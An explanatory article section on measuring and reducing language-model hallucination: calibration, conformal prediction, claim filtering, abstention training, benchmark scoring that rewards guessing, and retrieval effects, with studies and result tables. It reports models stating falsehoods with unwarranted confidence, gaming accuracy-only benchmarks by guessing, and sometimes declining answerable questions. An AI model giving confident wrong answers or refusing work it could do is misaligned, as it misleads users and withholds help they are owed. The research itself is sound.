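Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards accurate probabilities. If "Canberra" follows a certain phrase 80% of the time, the model scores best by giving it a probability of 80%. Later training on human rankings rewards the answers people prefer rather than accurate probabilities, so calibration can get worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed this on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the finished one was less so.

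The harm that training on human preferences does to calibration may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but that changing one number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. For example, if two options have probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 81% and 19%. The options keep their order, so the model still picks the same answer.

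Reasoning models bring a different problem, because their training usually rewards right answers and ignores stated confidence. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that also penalizes inaccurate confidence:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the model scores best on average by stating the true probability.

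This lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence values, which improved its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model tries. If a model almost never states 30% confidence, training can rarely reinforce that answer, even when it would have received a higher reward. They prove that how often the model states a confidence value limits the strength of the training signal for that value.

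To fix this, Wang and colleagues first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. The model then trains on an equal number of examples for each target value. Wang and colleagues report that this improved calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks when combined with any of five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. Later training can therefore improve calibration if developers reward it, although most of this evidence comes from a model with 8 billion parameters.

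### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any of these scores, however poor, and produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants the set to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The developer collects 99 calibration questions with known answers and gives each one a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right answer

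When a user asks a new question, its right answer also has a score, but nobody knows it yet. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are sorted from smallest to largest (assuming no ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, so that score becomes the threshold. In general, for n calibration questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

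k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The software then gives the user the set of all answers with a score at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. On the blurred medicine label from earlier, where the model gave the digit 8 a probability of 55% and the digit 3 a probability of 45%, the result would be "3 or 8". A chatbot or a robot can also ask for help when the set contains more than one answer.

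The guarantee applies to the average over all questions and does not apply to any particular one. If 90% of users photograph clear labels and 10% photograph blurred ones, a system that is right about every clear label and wrong about every blurred one would still meet a 90% guarantee.

The guarantee still holds when a model makes consistent errors, but the sets can become too large to be useful. If the model gives the wrong digit a probability of 99% and the right one 1%, the set will usually contain only the wrong digit, which counts towards the 10% of misses allowed. If more than 10% of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold rises to at least 0.99, and the sets then include every answer with a probability of 1% or more.

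The guarantee fails when new questions differ from the calibration set, because a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the developer calibrated the system on printed labels, but users start sending handwritten prescriptions. The model gives the right answers lower probabilities, so their scores rise, and perhaps only 60% of them fall below the old threshold. The stated guarantee would still be 90%, and nobody would know it was wrong without checking answers to the new questions.

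### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A paragraph has too many possible versions for software to list them in a set. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single answer and remove its least certain claims. They have GPT-4 split an answer into claims, write five more answers to the same question, and count how many of these contain each claim. An answer about Zelmarin might give:

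| Claim | Found in other answers | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a painkiller. | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| The limit is 3 tablets in 24 hours. | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| You must take it with food. | 3 of 5 | No |
| You should avoid grapefruit juice. | 2 of 5 | Yes |

Removing the false claim requires a cutoff above 3, which also removes the true warning about grapefruit juice. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error rate, the developer then applies the 90th smallest of these cutoffs to new answers. On average, at least 90% of the new answers will contain no false claims, provided that the new questions resemble the calibration questions.

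Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, labelling the answers by hand. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from 25–30% to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, the method removed about a quarter of the claims and raised the share by 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, it removed about a tenth for a similar gain. From a biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept a description of his career.

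A filtered answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a high target can produce empty or trivial answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured whether the filtered text still contained enough information to answer the question. It studied models that received reference documents with each question and found that high targets often left too little information. Small models trained to check whether a document supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

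Deleting claims can also break an argument, since the later steps of a mathematical solution make no sense if an earlier one is missing. Developers can have a language model repair the text, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the model may add new false claims. The paper proposes calibrating how the model generates answers, so that no claims need to be deleted afterwards.

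Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the guarantee did not hold when they added distracting material or used new questions that differed from the calibration data. An operator who changes the document collection, or whose users start asking about different subjects, would need to label new examples and recalculate the cutoff.

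## Can models be trained to say that they do not know?

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, as well as using software to filter out doubtful answers after the model has written them. This training makes models decline more often, but it is much harder to make them decline the right questions, or to do so at a level of risk that the user chooses.

### Why a pretrained model guesses

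In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to pretraining. They prove that a model would write falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. The proof links writing statements to the yes/no task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same kind of text as the training data, and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and labels it false otherwise. A model that does badly on the test must also write many falsehoods:

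share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their frequency in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if that total were too high or too low, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions of text.

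For a person whose birthday never appeared in the training data, one of 365 possible dates is right, so V is 1 and E is 364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. Since it labels nothing valid, δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

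Models make far fewer errors in spelling than in stating people's birthdays because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

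The model could memorize the facts it saw only once, so it won't necessarily get them wrong. The rule rests on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it, and the model has to guess those.

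The exact bound subtracts several corrections, the largest of which depends on the number of training examples N:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion examples, it is half a point and the minimum is about 19%.

Later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*. But the relationship does not explain every error. Models often invent references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

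The proof also applies only to pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training can move a language model toward this behavior, but the model's probabilities must then depart from those of its training text, so δ grows. This need not make the model's stated confidence less accurate, because that accuracy is a different kind of calibration.

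### Tests that reward guessing

Later training reduces hallucinations without eliminating them. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

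They propose deducting points for mistakes, as some school exams do. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points (the 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0.

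Researchers have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the scoring rule, so that a single model can adjust to the penalty and do well at every threshold. They also want popular benchmarks to adopt the rule, since developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

### Similar accuracy, very different errors

OpenAI's comparison of two of its small models shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no instructions about guessing and then with an instruction to guess if unsure. The results, in percent, were:

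| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Guessing gave it about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong.

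Even so, without instructions GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would have scored better by declining every question.

### How strong is the argument?

The evidence that benchmarks cause hallucinations is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but not that developers trained models to guess for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, so leaderboard scores evidently weren't its only consideration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

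To support their argument, Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they didn't, software replaced the answer with "I don't know". For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a team judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject the method. When the questions stated a penalty for mistakes, the method improved every model's score. Scores also improved when the questions stated that mistakes carried no penalty, but then the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

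Better search and larger models could make declining to answer less important, because models would know more answers. But Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as when someone was born if they have never published their birthday.

They accept two other limitations. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a model that follows stated thresholds well may still misjudge ordinary questions. The scoring also does not account for answers like "Probably 3, but it could be 8", which may help a patient more than a plain answer or a refusal.

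A harder problem is that a penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to decline but does not help it recognise when it is wrong. If a model is 95% confident in a common misconception, the rule at t = 0.75 still favours answering.

### Training with different rewards

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for right answers alone, which counts declining as a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this harms their ability to decline. It tested 20 models on questions they should decline or challenge, for example because of a false premise or missing information. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better. The models tested have since been replaced, but *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still concludes from earlier evaluations that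 neither size nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models with the reward that Wang and colleagues later used, which penalizes inaccurate confidence. They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. The model still answers every question, so coverage falls only when a user or a program discards low-confidence answers. But Wang and colleagues found that this reward can improve calibration without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

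Developers can instead reward declining directly. TruthRL, for example, gives different rewards for right answers, refusals and mistakes. An older method, R-Tuning, uses no rewards and trains a model on examples that express uncertainty about questions it doesn't seem able to answer. Rewarding refusals risks teaching the model to decline everything. If a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.6 points per answer on average, so it does better by always declining. It then gives no right answers for training to reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a study in which training collapsed in this way.

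In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training the model with training a separate checker. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with rewards that penalized mistakes, using four variants and three runs of each. The variants showed no consistent gains. The training was short, so this is weak evidence against the approach in general.

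For the checker, they generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained a copy of the model, with a small set of added parameters, to predict which were right. Software then showed an answer only if the predicted probability was above the threshold. For comparison, they used the original model's own judgement of whether each answer was true, adjusted to match how often it was right. On new questions from the same trivia dataset, the results averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85% were:

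| Method | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Right per 1,000 questions | Wrong per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 156 | 46 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 264 | 45 |

The checker let through about 108 more right answers per 1,000 questions without letting through more wrong ones. But the system still declined more than two-thirds of the questions. On a second dataset, the checker beat the original model's judgement but scored worse than it would have by declining every question, so its skill did not fully carry over to new kinds of questions.

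### What happens inside a model when it declines?

A model might decline to answer because it is unsure, or because a question merely resembles ones it learned to refuse. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o and three openly available models. They made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, with four options each, and measured the models' confidence. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining.

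A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined in the second. This confidence mattered about ten times as much as the other factors tested, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The confidence a model stated in words also helped predict its refusals, though it was worse at identifying wrong answers.

To test whether confidence causes refusals, researchers changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its states when it was confident and when it was not, then added or subtracted this difference as it read new questions. The model declined less when they increased its confidence and more when they decreased it. However, they had selected the original questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to decline. The difference may therefore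 partly represent a tendency to decline, which would make the result less surprising.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that control this decision, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it began its reply:

margin = highest logit for a token that starts an answer − highest logit for a token that starts a refusal

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched whether the models then answered 97.6% of the time. Margins were usually lower for questions that could not be answered from the available information, so the margin partly reflected whether a question was answerable. But for 27% of these unanswerable questions, the margin was at or above zero.

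About 5% of each model's components had a clear effect on the margin. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured declining acted later but were often too weak to reverse the decision. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favoured declining a thousandfold, the models still answered unanswerable questions almost as often as before.

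A small network that read the activity of all these components decided whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did, and it wrongly declined answerable questions less than half as often. The models therefore seem to lose some information about whether to answer before they reply. But the questions that should have been declined had no answer or lacked necessary information, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned a wrong dose and is asked an ordinary question about it. HalluHard's test of obscure paintings suggests that models also fail to detect gaps in their knowledge when a subject seems partly familiar.

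### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues' proposal works only if models adjust to the penalty stated in the question. The four leading models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

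Kumaran and colleagues also found that models declined more questions at higher thresholds. But according to Moon, GPT-4o still declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule should have answered every question.

Moon tested the idea more thoroughly on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Stating the rule with a 75% threshold made them decline 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the refusal rate but lowered it by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

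Without the extra line, their choices were also inconsistent. A model that is confident enough to answer at a threshold of 90% should also answer at 50%, but one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

The models might have lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon gave them one. For example, a prompt stated that an answer had a 70% chance of being right, then asked whether to give it. The model should give the answer if the threshold for answering is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Better confidence estimates alone would therefore not have fixed their behaviour. Frontier models respond more to the threshold, but their negative scores show that they also fall short.

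Software can apply the threshold instead, which guarantees that the system never answers more questions when the threshold rises. But the software still needs accurate probabilities. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one trivia dataset and used them on another, the system did worse at a 75% threshold than the models did with the added "I abstain" line.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get better decisions from instructions alone. Their prompt asks for the model's confidence, states rewards for answering and declining, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on questions about mostly obscure subjects, per 100 questions, with scores calculated for two penalties:

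| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 45 | 52 | 3 | −6 | −110 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 16 | −24 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 20 | −16 |

Zong and colleagues consider the plain instruction to say "I don't know" impractical because it makes the model decline so often, and Llama-3-8B declined almost every question. But for GPT-5 mini, it was the only method with a positive score when the penalty for a mistake was 3 points. It would be a poor choice for a quiz app but perhaps the best of the four methods for questions about medicine doses. For GPT-5 mini, a simple cutoff on stated confidence also did slightly better than the longer I-CALM prompt, although I-CALM did better on the other two models tested.

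### How often do leading models decline?

Refusal rates differ widely between companies. Kalai and colleagues' published scores make it possible to work out approximate rates on SimpleQA for the four leading models, which they tested in February 2026. In percent of all questions, these are:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 |
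| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Opus 4.5 but almost never declined, so the two gave wrong answers about equally often. When told to guess, Opus 4.5 got about 9 more questions right per 100. This suggests about a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with just over half of those it gave. It was therefore reasonably good at choosing which questions to decline, but it also withheld some correct answers.

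AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, covers somewhat newer models and subtracts points for mistakes. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly. The blog Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

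GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it answered about 37% wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and did not commit to an answer on about 6%. The blog's figure of 1.5 wrong answers for every right one comes from dividing 86 by 57, but the correct figure is about 0.65 (37 divided by 57). If Opus 4.7 had the same accuracy, it would have answered about 15% of the questions wrongly and declined most of the other 28%.

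All of these models have successors, whose rates may be different.

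## Do the three methods help or hinder one another?

Developers often combine retrieval, citations and confidence estimates in one product. The methods can hinder one another, because retrieved documents can make a model answer when it should decline, or make it confident in a wrong answer. But checking an answer against a document or an image can expose mistakes that the model makes consistently.

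### Documents make models decline less

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the documents in the prompt held enough information to answer them. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that names CERN is sufficient, while a text about the causes of 404 errors is relevant but insufficient.

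A text counts as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a wrong one. This lets a system apply the label to new questions whose answers nobody has checked. Experts labelled 115 difficult examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels. The models' responses to these examples, in percent, were:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
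|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Only 52 of the examples had insufficient documents, so Gemini's 40.4% error rate on them comes from 21 wrong answers. Still, three of the four models gave wrong answers to more than a third of these questions when they could have declined to answer.

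Retrieval also made models decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Declining less is good when the documents contain the answer, but models also guessed when the documents didn't contain it. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient documents. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

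Training on refusals did not fix this. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples with documents. In the 400 examples where they had chosen insufficient documents, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On questions that require combining several facts, the model's refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples apparently influenced the model more than the 400 refusals did. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

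### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which gave the chatbots material for answers but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

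The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that rebutted one rose from 51% to 65%, as refusals fell from 31% to zero, so the chatbots became more useful as well as more harmful. In 2024, they repeated the false claim in 26% of the responses that weren't refusals (18 out of 69). If they had answered every question with that error rate, they would have repeated 26% of the claims instead of 18%. Answering more questions could therefore explain about 8 points of the 17-point rise, and worse answers the other 9.

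Web search may not be the cause of either change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated the chatbots to answer more prompts, and the audit can't separate the effect of those updates from that of web search. Perplexity was already a search engine in 2023, yet it went from repeating no false claims in 2024 to repeating 46% in 2025. Euronews (2025) notes that the audit does not explain this increase.

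The results also vary a lot from month to month. In July 2025, NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims only 20% of the time. In its June 2025 report, NewsGuard attributed that month's poor results to breaking news, when false claims spread before reliable reporting appears. The choice of claims could therefore explain part of the yearly increase. NewsGuard also has a business interest in showing that chatbots rely on bad sources.

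NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and put the rate at just over 28%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots did surprisingly well. The evidence does not show a steady decline.

### Search results that conflict or mislead

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, studied bad search results more directly. They wrote 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting answers or no correct answer at all, and refined them until several models failed. Accuracy, in percent, was:

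| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024, so the search results seem to have displaced correct answers that the model could give without them. Unhelpful results did about as much harm as conflicting ones. Some of the lost answers may have become refusals, since DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models did.

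The way a model searches also matters. Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, while the OpenAI models used ChatGPT's own search. Given pasted results instead, GPT-4.1 scored 14.6%, slightly worse than without search. GPT-5's large gain suggests newer models can handle bad results much better, but the benchmark was already public, so GPT-5 might have found the answers online. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions.

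Better search would not remove all the errors. Even when given only a document with the right answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%.

### Confidence in a wrong document

Giving a model documents changes how to interpret measures of its uncertainty. Agreement among its repeated answers then reflects what the documents contain as well as what the model learned in training, so a false document can make the answers agree.

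In the earlier example without documents, a model gave three different maximum doses of Zelmarin across ten answers, so the semantic entropy was 0.90. Suppose a search returns a web page that wrongly gives the maximum dose as 8. If the model copies the page in all ten answers, the entropy falls to 0. A citation check also passes because the page exists and supports the answer, so the user gets a wrong dose with a source and high confidence.

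If pages like this one are right 90% of the time, the confidence should be lower:

P(answer is right) ≈ P(answer matches the page) × P(page is right) = 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9

Agreement among answers estimates only the first factor, and the second requires separate evidence about the source. If the search also returned the manufacturer's leaflet, the model might answer "3" five times and "8" five times. The entropy would rise to 0.69, and the user would get a warning. This works only if the search finds both sources and the model doesn't pick one of them every time.

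Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that existing measures were inconsistent and mostly got worse when prompts included documents. They propose five rules for how uncertainty should change. Suppose the question is the name of Manchester United's stadium, and a document correctly gives it as Old Trafford:

- If the model answers "Old Trafford" with and without the document, its uncertainty should fall.
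- If it answers "Wembley" both times, its uncertainty should rise.
- If it switches from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford", the new answer should be less uncertain than the old one.
- If it switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", the new answer should be more uncertain.
- If the document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, so should the uncertainty.

Existing uncertainty measures satisfied only two of these rules and broke the other three in most cases. A correction based on the rules made the measures better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the rules assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. When the false page makes the model change its answer from 3 tablets to 8, the third rule requires uncertainty to fall, but the patient needs it to rise.

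### Checking answers against the image

Grounding can improve a confidence estimate when it adds evidence that the model's own answers lack. In *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025) checked 75 answers about medical images by hand and found 25 cases in which the model was consistently wrong. In one, it kept naming the lung and spinal cord when asked about a brain scan. A second model, trained to outline body parts, could not find a lung in the scan.

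Their method has the vision-language model answer each question 20 times, measures how well the answers agree, and uses a second model to score how well they fit the image:

confidence = agreement × (image score)^(1/T) + C

T and C are constants fitted on questions with known answers. If all 20 answers name the lung but the second model detects no lung in the image, agreement is 1 and the image score is 0. With C = 0.2, confidence falls from 100% to 20%.

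The second model does not have to draw an outline. It can also measure the similarity between the answer and the image, or answer a yes/no question about whether they match. The table shows the expected calibration error when semantic entropy measures agreement. "Rescaled" means that Padhi and colleagues adjusted the agreement score with a temperature but did not use the image:

| Questions | Agreement alone | Rescaled | Best image check | Worst image check |
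|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Medical images (Slake) | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008 | 0.247 |

On medical images, the worst image check gave worse results than rescaling alone. Even the best result is less impressive than it looks, because the medical model got most questions wrong, and a formula that gave nearly every answer the same low confidence could also score close to zero. The study does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method separates right answers from wrong ones. The models were small and are now old.

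The check works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. A model that shares the first one's language prior may accept the same wrong answer. Models trained with boxes have also drawn them around things that aren't there.

### Combining confidence with sufficient documents

A system could decline every question that its documents don't contain enough information to answer, but it would lose many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. The models had often learned the answer in training, and sometimes the documents supplied a missing step or the question had only two possible answers to guess between.

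Joren and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the language model's errors from both its confidence and whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is above a cutoff that the developer chooses.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma's accuracy rose by over 10% when the system answered only the questions it was surest about, but did not improve on Musique, a harder set. The label also does not protect against the false page about Zelmarin, because a page that clearly gives a wrong dose counts as sufficient.

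When documents are insufficient, a system can also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a Google product that does this. For example, if a project document gives only a server's ID number, the system can look up the ID in another database to find the server's specifications.

### A guarantee for answers based on retrieval

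Conformal prediction can account for errors in both retrieval and answering. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of passages that should include the most relevant one and, for each passage, a set of answers that should include a correct one. It then gives the user all the answers, with duplicates removed.

The developer divides the allowed errors between the two stages. For a 90% guarantee, the system might be allowed to miss the relevant passage 4% of the time and the right answer 6% of the time. It then fails at most 10% of the time, even if the two failures never coincide. TRAQ searches for the division that gives the smallest sets, and this search made them 16.2% smaller on average.

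In tests with GPT-3.5, the sets met their targets but were large, averaging 5.9 to 12.6 different answers at 90% coverage, depending on the dataset. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system returned Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. The set includes the right answer, James Mason, but the user still has to work out which one it is.

Li and colleagues also tested only questions for which the search returned the relevant passage in its top 20 results and the model answered correctly at least once in 30 attempts. The guarantee doesn't cover other questions, which are often the ones where users most need a warning. Like other conformal guarantees, it could fail if someone added false pages to the collection after calibration.

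### Which errors get past all three?

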